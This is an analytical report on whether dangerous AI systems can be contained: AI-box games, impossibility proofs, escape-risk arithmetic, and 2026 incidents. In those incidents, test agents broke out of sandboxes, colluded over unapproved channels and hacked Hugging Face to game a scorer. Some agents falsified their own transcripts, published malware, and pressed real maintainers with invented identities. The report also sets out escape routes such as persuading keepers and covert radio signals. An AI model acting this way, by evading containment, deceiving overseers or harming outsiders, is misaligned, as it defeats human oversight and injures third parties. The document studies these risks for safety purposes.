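# Whether a dangerous AI system can be kept contained, and what follows when careful developers hold back alone

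## What does it mean to restrict a dangerous AI, and what would make the restriction last?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm in two broad ways. People may misuse it, for instance to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Or the system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment matters more now that many AI models work as agents, which take actions through tools over many steps. An agent with a bad goal can run commands, change files and send network traffic without going through a person.

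People who fear dangerous AI systems usually propose a restriction (informally, a "leash"), meaning any limit on a system's connections, permissions, users or release. Their proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and state projects that train the most capable models. One question is whether a restriction can last when the system is both capable and valuable. Another is whether unilateral restraint makes the world safer or only leaves a capability to someone less careful. Unilateral restraint means holding back from building or releasing a capability without assurance that rivals will do the same. Critics call it voluntary or unilateral disarmament, and some think the matter is settled. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* concluded in August 2026 that "unilateral disarmament does not work."

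### Five kinds of restriction

The oldest proposal is isolation, which means running the system on machines with no links to the outside, or only a few monitored ones. The general term is containment, or "boxing" in older usage, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its keepers allow. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, lists two difficulties. The system may find a way to act on the world directly, or it may persuade its human contact to let it out, which people have explored in role-playing games. Programmers routinely use a milder form of isolation called a "sandbox", a closed-off space where a program can run without affecting the rest of the computer.

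A developer can also leave the system connected but limit its permissions. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, started with a default that required it to ask a person before changing any file or running any command.

Limiting who may use a system protects against bad users more than against the system itself. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes how the company opened it to only a few large technology firms, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The aim was to give defenders a head start. The arrangement still exists in a more elaborate form. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can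 use Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas.

A developer's restrictions on a model depend on who holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up control over users from the start.

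A developer can go further by withholding release and keeping the trained model in house, which was roughly Mythos Preview's status for the general public in April. This protects well against misuse by strangers but rather poorly against escape. Staff can still use the model, a thief can copy its weights, and if it is a misaligned agent, it is already running inside the company's network.

The last restriction is not to build the system at all, and developers have so far applied it only in part. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its own agents caused a security breach. A milder version is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The term came into wider use on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published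 a statement named "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted those tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary; they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

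### How a restriction ends

Sometimes an AI system escapes containment. The breach that led to OpenAI's pause began when agents left their intended environment without permission from anyone at the company and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for the public.

Perhaps more often, the owner loosens the restriction. Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Nine weeks after the April announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguard that the company considered sufficient: the system automatically hands risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot fulfil them. Anthropic had said from the beginning that wider access would depend on better safeguards,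 so the release followed its stated plan. Whether the public is as safe as before depends on how well the filter sorts requests, and filtering is a weaker protection than limiting access to a short list of customers.

Claude Code's permission prompts weakened less deliberately. People who must approve every step stop reading what they approve. By the time Anthropic changed the default, users were accepting 97% of the prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but reviewers who almost never refuse provide little protection. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default. In this mode, the model decides on permissions itself, and automatic safeguards check its actions before they run. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode was at least as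 safe as manual review on every measure. If that is right, the old restriction had stopped being effective while it was still formally in force.

Someone else may also build a system with looser restrictions or none. About a month after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed the test. Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) added that OpenAI's model was generally available, which mattered most for Project Glasswing.

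The equivalence was overstated, though. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that some comparisons had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that the partners' version was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing exploits, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos), but Anthropic seems to have had a real lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

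Open-weight models reach similar capabilities a little later, and they are harder to deal with because nobody can recall them. The British institute, AISI, found in 2026 that on narrow hacking tasks the best open models matched closed models released four or five months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. It warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent jump in capability seen in Mythos and GPT-5.5. For less demanding attacks, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged freely available models already "extremely useful" across a range of offensive tasks. Even if a company guards its own model perfectly, that may stop protecting anyone once an open model can do the same things.

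### Two senses of "stable"

Calling a restriction stable may mean that it lasts over time or, in the game-theory sense, that no party would be better off dropping it. A restriction often has one of these properties without the other.

A restriction can fail even when no one has an incentive to drop it. OpenAI had nothing to gain from letting the agents in its test environment loose on Hugging Face, and neither did its competitors, but the agents found a way out. A restriction can also last for a while when its owner would profit from dropping it, either out of habit or because no capable rival has appeared yet.

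A small calculation makes the incentive sense more exact. Suppose that all the other developers keep their restrictions. A developer that drops its own saves the safety cost, *c*: the speed, money or usefulness that it gives up by being careful. In exchange it raises the probability of a disaster by some amount *p*, and the disaster would cost that developer *L*. Dropping the restriction pays when

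*c* > *p* × *L*.

*L* includes only the developer's own loss, not the harm to everyone else, so a restriction can be well worth having for the public and still leave the company that bears it worse off. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, made the related point in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors involved.

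Developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if each gains by dropping its restriction whether or not the others drop theirs, yet all would do better if all kept them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes this comparison, reporting a fear among American companies and officials that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. Formal models of such races include much more than the incentive to drop a restriction, such as how rivals react, but that incentive is enough to show that stronger containment does nothing to preserve a restriction its developer wants to remove.

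### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, addressed both questions before today's AI systems existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He then asked whether people could avoid or control this event, and concluded that they could do neither.

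Vinge argued against control by taking up a proposal from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, who thought people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, five years of the prisoner's thought take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge supposed that within some years of its own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

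Vinge argued that competition would defeat attempts at avoidance. He wrote that the economic and military advantage of every advance in automation is so great that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were deeply afraid of it. He made this sweeping claim about motives without citing a prohibition that had failed in this way.

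Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued the other side in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article for the magazine Wired about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves and small groups could build them from knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He considered technical shields against them and found these unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and even on pursuing some knowledge.

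Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, alone and without preconditions. By his account, the United States reasoned that such weapons are very hard to develop the first time but easy to copy afterwards, so a country that develops them makes them easier for its future enemies to acquire. This argument for unilateral restraint does not depend on anyone else's goodwill, but Joy did not rely on it alone. He feared an arms race, which he thought would be very hard to end once begun, and he wanted verification on an "unprecedented scale". This would include private companies, because the new technologies had no clear line between commercial and military uses.

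Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that this would drive the fields underground and leave the expertise to "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists. It would also be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and it would deprive patients of cures. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, such as a rule against making machines that can reproduce in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-replicating machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. That design is a restriction in the sense used here, built into the product, and it has the advantage of letting most of the field continue.

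How far Kurzweil's objection applies to present-day AI depends on who could replace a careful developer. He and Joy both had in mind technologies within reach of small groups. That assumption made Joy's warning more urgent and his remedy harder to enforce. Training a frontier model in 2026 costs enormous sums, so only a few rival companies and states could take a careful developer's place at the front. The terrorist in Kurzweil's example could do so later, once the weights of a comparable model are free to download.

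### Why a restriction is already a way of holding back

Vinge's third argument, made almost in passing, connects the two questions. It concerns building rules into a machine's mind instead of isolating the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would yield "a device whose ability was clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about isolation, that a system able to do a great deal of good needs some way to act on the world and can use the same way to do harm.

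Engineers face a smaller version of this problem. A programmer who must approve each command cannot start a large task and walk away. A sandbox avoids the constant questions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, which asks for fewer approvals, users shipped about 25% more code changes. That figure comes from the company selling the tool, and the people who switched may already have been busier, so it is at best a rough measure of how much the prompts had slowed them down.

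A restriction aimed at a few dangerous subjects can leave a model almost as useful for everything else, which Vinge did not allow for. On one test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 with its safeguards scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The restriction does hinder people whose honest work resembles dangerous work closely enough to trigger the filter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted that some legitimate biology and security research would end up with the weaker model.

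A developer that restricts its systems gives up some speed or usefulness, and to that extent it is already holding back, even if it never misses a release date. Rivals can exploit a month of extra testing just as they can exploit a month's pause in training, though they gain little if the developer gives up little. A developer can limit its exposure by making a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if others do the same, or only until they pull ahead. Such a promise is easier to make, but the least careful rival can bring it to an end.

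## Can a system more capable than its keepers be contained in principle?

Vinge's case against confinement rested on an imagined scene in which a fast-thinking prisoner gives its slow captors advice that happens to free it. Later writers have debated whether the captors would give in, whether they could use the advice safely or check the prisoner's intentions, and how long the confinement would last. Most of these writers have in mind a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". But the arguments begin to apply earlier, once a system is better than its keepers at whatever would get it out, such as finding flaws in software.

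### Talking to the gatekeeper

People used to tell Eliezer Yudkowsky that they could not imagine anything a machine might type that would make them release it. In 2002 he began offering them a bet. One person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and the two exchange text messages in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or into accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to free itself, does not count. The AI player may lie and invent the results of any test the gatekeeper pretends to run, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse everything and even drop out of character, but must keep talking. Afterwards the players reveal only who won.

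Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising them $10 and $20 if he failed. He won both games. He later played three more against people who had staked up to $5,000, winning one and losing two, according to *AI-box experiment*, a critical wiki entry. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Corwin set no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Corwin's gatekeepers released him in many of the games, but not all.

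A single win by the AI player refutes a person who claims that no words could ever persuade them. The AI player is also human, short of time and limited to one way out, handicaps that a real system would not have. But giving in during a game has no effect on the world, and a real keeper has options that the rules exclude. One commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said he would respond to a real AI's offer by thinking it over for a night and asking other people. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half, but argues that this probably would not carry over to real confinement, since an imprisoned Yudkowsky would be very unlikely to talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours.

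The secrecy makes the games hard to interpret. Yudkowsky withheld the winning argument because he expected anyone who read it to say it would not have worked on them. That is a fair point, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether the argument had anything to do with AI. For example, an AI player might say that a win would draw public attention to the dangers of AI. This could persuade a gatekeeper who cares about those dangers, but it would not help a real AI escape. According to the wiki entry, Yudkowsky beat people from his own circle and lost to outsiders. Russell Wallace, one of the two who beat him, said he had taken the question seriously but never came close to letting the AI out.

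Even the stakes are unclear. Under the 2002 terms, Yudkowsky owed the gatekeeper $20 if he failed, but in a later account of what seems to be the same game, he wrote that the gatekeeper paid him $20 when he succeeded. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the players are treated as a random sample. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They make it plausible that a persuasive system could sometimes win over a lone keeper, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

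Keepers do not have to work alone, however. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of their report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that several people should have to authorise anything dangerous. If a system had an independent 50% chance of persuading each of five keepers, it would persuade all five about 3% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, since an argument that works on one keeper may work on the rest, but a failed attempt on any of them could also raise the alarm. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

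### Acting on the answers

Yudkowsky later argued that a contained AI could act on the world without persuading anyone to release it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, he imagines an AI that is allowed to speak to only one person, Alice. Her employers want it to produce technology that no human could have invented, so Alice will have to build things and carry out procedures that she does not fully understand. Even if she is loyal, suspicious and has no intention of releasing the AI, it can act through her. Her employers could prevent this by burying the computers in concrete, but the AI would then be useless.

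Turchin (2021) borrows an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, a study of how to combine many containment measures. An AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that the new formula will lower human fertility in the long run and so reduce the strain on the environment. It does this without leaving its box or telling anyone to release it, since the people who make the toothpaste carry out the change.

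How much this matters depends on how hard the output is to check. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so Alice can use the result safely without understanding how the AI found it. Medicines are harder to check. A trial can establish that a drug works and does no visible harm for some years, but it might well miss an effect like the one in Lem's story. A plan for running an economy would be harder still, since people could test it only by carrying it out. Alice's position is therefore weakest when she asks for the large and unfamiliar inventions that would justify building a superintelligence.

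In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a narrower design, an "oracle" that only answers questions. The AI Alignment Forum lists containment methods from this and related work. Keepers could cut the system off from all machinery, limit its inputs and outputs, and reset its memory from time to time. They could also place it in a virtual world where bad intentions might come out before they did any damage. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

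The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested allowing the system to give only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers let it choose among about a million (2²⁰) possible messages, which is far too few to smuggle out a working program. A one-megabyte program would take about eight million answers. But the same limit applies to what the keepers can learn, and even a short answer can be harmful. Turchin gives the example of an AI that sincerely advises generals that a nuclear first strike is worth the risk.

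In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the available methods into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it acceptable goals. Capability control includes boxing, rewards that humans hand out, deliberately limited hardware or data, and tripwires that shut a system down when it shows signs of danger. Bostrom regarded all of these as temporary. He thought no one could restrain a superintelligence for ever, so developers would eventually have to give it good values. If he is right, a box only has to last until developers have reason to trust the system inside it. According to a commentary on the book at IEET, an institute for ethics and technology, developers need to have their methods in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to correct.

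### Testing the program for harm

Developers would then need a way to decide when to release the system. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, points out that they cannot rely on watching how it behaves. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have every reason to behave well until it was free. Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops pretending a "treacherous turn".

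*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no method of inspecting a program can be right in every case. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever and loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop. Either prediction would be wrong.

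Let *R* be the AI's program and *D* its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. The keepers want a test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and "false" if it would not. They would let the program run only if the test returned "false". No such test exists, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* only computes, and has no connection to the outside world.
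2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, does something that definitely harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* finishes on *I*, and only then, because *T* cannot hurt anyone by itself.
4. Run the test on HaltHarm. The result reveals whether *T* finishes on *I*. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

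Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program and can do at least one harmful thing. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem for every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the difficulty to almost any question about what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues think it also covers whether a program is superintelligent. If so, keepers could have no perfect test for when they need stronger containment.

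The proof is sound, but the paper's title goes well beyond it. None of the four steps depends on the system being intelligent. They apply equally to the set of all programs that someone might install on a phone, and people use phones every day without much harm from this. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence, since learning systems are harder to predict. That judgement about learning systems seems reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

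Much also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define "containable". Their keepers must stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. A more cautious keeper could refuse to run any program without a proof that it is harmless. As long as the proofs were correct, no harmful program would run, but some harmless ones would never run, perhaps including most of the useful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues say that some rate of error is unavoidable in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule out a keeper whose only errors are refusals to run harmless programs.

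The theorem does not prevent engineers from proving things about particular programs either. They already do so with formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues say it has been used in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but object that it works only for very restricted programs, and that a machine restricted so tightly could not help with epidemics or climate change. This may well be true of the AI itself. But the keepers could instead verify the software around it, such as the component that passes or blocks its messages, which can be small and simple however complicated the AI is.

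The third step is also odd because it assumes that isolation works. *T* is harmless because it has no connection to the outside world. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out an infallible procedure for deciding which programs may act on the world, but they do not prove anything about how secure isolation can be.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater would base containment on limits that physics and mathematics place on any mind. One of their examples is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally possible, so extra intelligence does not help. They describe people defending a secret message against an AI whose abilities keep growing. The defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, change to stronger encryption, and finally resort to the pad.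 Each step makes the attack harder and gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they expect it to provide delay and detection, not perfect containment.

Such limits block only the routes that the designers thought of. A one-time pad doesn't help if someone can be bribed for the key. Turchin recalls Stuxnet, the computer worm that got into Iranian facilities without needing an internet connection, and suggests that an AI could leave an isolated machine on a flash drive in the same way. He also mentions that a computer might send radio signals by writing to its own memory in a certain pattern. Engineers can close each of these routes once they know about it, but a more capable system may know about more routes than they do.

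### How small risks add up

Even an excellent box may fail if it has to hold for long enough. Suppose that each contained system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in any month. (The figure is only for illustration, as nobody has measured the real one.) A hundred such systems running for ten years add up to 12,000 system-months. The chance of getting through all of them without an escape is

0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30,

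which leaves a chance of about 70% that at least one system gets out. To bring this down to 1%, the monthly risk for each system would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million.

This calculation assumes that each system-month is independent. But copies of one model running on the same software will share many of the same weaknesses. If the hundred systems could only fail together, they would count as one system, and the chance of an escape in ten years would be only 1.2%. The actual chance is probably somewhere between 1.2% and 70%. Shared weaknesses make a first escape less likely for a given monthly risk, but they also mean that a hundred systems might escape at once.

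The risk will also probably change from year to year. A year's hazard is the total risk across all systems in that year. In the example, the first year's hazard is 100 × 12 × 0.0001 = 0.12. The chance of no escape is about e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the hazards so far.

If the keepers improve their methods and halve the hazard every year, the sum 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.03 + … never exceeds 0.24, so the chance that an escape ever happens is about 21%. If the systems improve faster than the keepers and the hazard doubles every year, the sum after four years is 0.12 + 0.24 + 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.8, and the chance that something has escaped is about 83%. With a constant hazard, the chance over the same four years would be about 38%.

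Containment has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if *H* always stays below some fixed limit. If the hazard is constant, however small, *H* grows without limit and an escape is bound to happen eventually. The same is true if the hazard falls too slowly. For example, if it is 0.12 in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, an escape is still bound to happen, although it would take about 180 years to become more likely than not. Adding more systems makes *H* harder to limit. If their number doubles every year, the keepers must cut the risk per system by three quarters each year to halve the total yearly risk.

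Keepers who need to contain a system for only a few years are in a much better position. At the same monthly risk, a single system has about a 0.4% chance of escaping within three years. An escape need not be a catastrophe, as the 2026 breach at Hugging Face showed, and if the keepers detect it in time, they may learn how to prevent the next one. The danger is greatest if nobody can stop the first system that escapes.

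### Few systems, few uses, limited intelligence

Turchin accepts that any box will fail eventually and asks what it could do in the meantime. He compares containment to the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. Most of those safeguards exist to prevent a runaway chain reaction from starting, and engineers do not try to control one once it has. For AI, the runaway reaction would be unlimited self-improvement, so Turchin mainly aims to keep a system of roughly human ability from turning itself into a superintelligence.

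He would first ration its use. If keepers ask an oracle only 1,000 questions, and each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, they have about a 90% chance of getting through all of them safely. They can get more from each question by asking the oracle to write a narrower program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, and then using that program instead.

Turchin would then surround the system with several layers of defence: a design that fails safely, monitoring that catches a treacherous turn as it begins, isolation from the outside world, and measures against a system that has already escaped. If four layers each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Even thirty very weak measures, each failing independently 90% of the time, would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

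These figures depend heavily on the layers failing independently, and Turchin concedes that a powerful enough agent might get through or around them all. If there is a 1% chance that the system inside is that capable, the overall chance of failure is slightly more than 1%, about a hundred times the figure obtained by multiplying the four layers' failure rates. Adding a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly change it. Layers work well against accidents and attackers of limited skill, but Turchin does not recommend them for a superintelligence, partly because it might defeat them all.

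Turchin thinks the keepers have a real advantage over a weaker system. A boxed AI trying to improve itself in secret would need a method that it could already invent and that left no visible trace. The most effective methods tend to be conspicuous. Building a working model of itself, for instance, would more than double the system's use of computing power. There may also be a short period between when a system first thinks of deceiving its keepers and when it learns to hide the thought. Keepers who could read its reasoning might catch it then. He admits that this period could be as short as a millisecond, and that the internal workings of most neural networks are opaque to observers.

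He guesses that a system equivalent to about ten people working together could be both useful and containable, and that one equivalent to more than a thousand would break most of his defences. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on how many people one boss typically manages in a small organisation. These figures are hard to apply to real models, which may be far better than any person at one task and worse than most people at another. A model that is mediocre overall but superb at breaking into computers might be especially hard to contain with software.

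Turchin's other conditions are easier to compare with current practice, which does not meet them. He had in mind a single program that would run on one computer and that its owners would seldom use at full strength. He wrote that any containment system would eventually break if millions of different AIs ran for many years. Companies now sell access to their models to as many customers as they can, and Yudkowsky points out that these models are trained on machines connected to the internet. Turchin also expected the full containment system to cost billions of dollars and take years to build, by which time new kinds of AI might have made it obsolete. He doubted that anyone in an arms race would find the time or money for it. He thought it might be worth building if countries developed advanced AI together in a single project lasting decades, like the physics laboratory CERN.

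## How well did containment hold when capable models were tested in 2026?

Until 2026, the debate about containment relied mostly on games, proofs and thought experiments. Between July and September that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that AI agents being tested had acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

The best-documented cases all arose in tests of hacking ability. A typical exercise is "capture the flag", in which an agent must break into a practice network and bring back a hidden piece of data. Testers usually switch off the filters that come with public models to find out the most a model can do, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone else. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. Only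 the OpenAI case tested isolation in the strict sense, while the others are evidence of what capable models do without it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and inside a sealed environment, but both barriers failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to its servers.

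Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so the break-in was probably unnecessary even for cheating.

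The version of the report published by Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, adds that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so ignorance does little to excuse them. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is a problem for any plan that relies on copies of a model failing separately, since hundreds of agents were soon using what one had discovered.

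The agents had been exchanging messages for more than three days when activity fell sharply on 12 July because many runs ended. The investigators could not find out why they ended, so the drop is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had noticed. The company disclosed the breach on 21 July.

Two members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the message archive and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning step by step. Their access was unusually good, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI wrote its own report, which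 the investigators had not seen and did not try to confirm.

Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had learned to tamper with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified actions. The tampering was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

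### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

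In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

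The earliest of these attacks dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed either. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The delay is perhaps the most worrying part of the record, since a competitor's publication prompted Anthropic to start looking.

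In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had revised that view, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It identified two faults in the models themselves: "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", meaning they were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

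The main evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the software. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model carried on in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs.

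A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But when one added line told the model outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues largely because it has already begun. If so, a rule given at the start of a long task only weakly restrains the model by the end.

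Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. But it was examining its own products, and it relied on AI graders whose judgements it could not fully check by hand. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

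### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise. AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5; the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol.

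In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the maintainers to accept the code. The maintainers were real people with no connection to the test, and one of them refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

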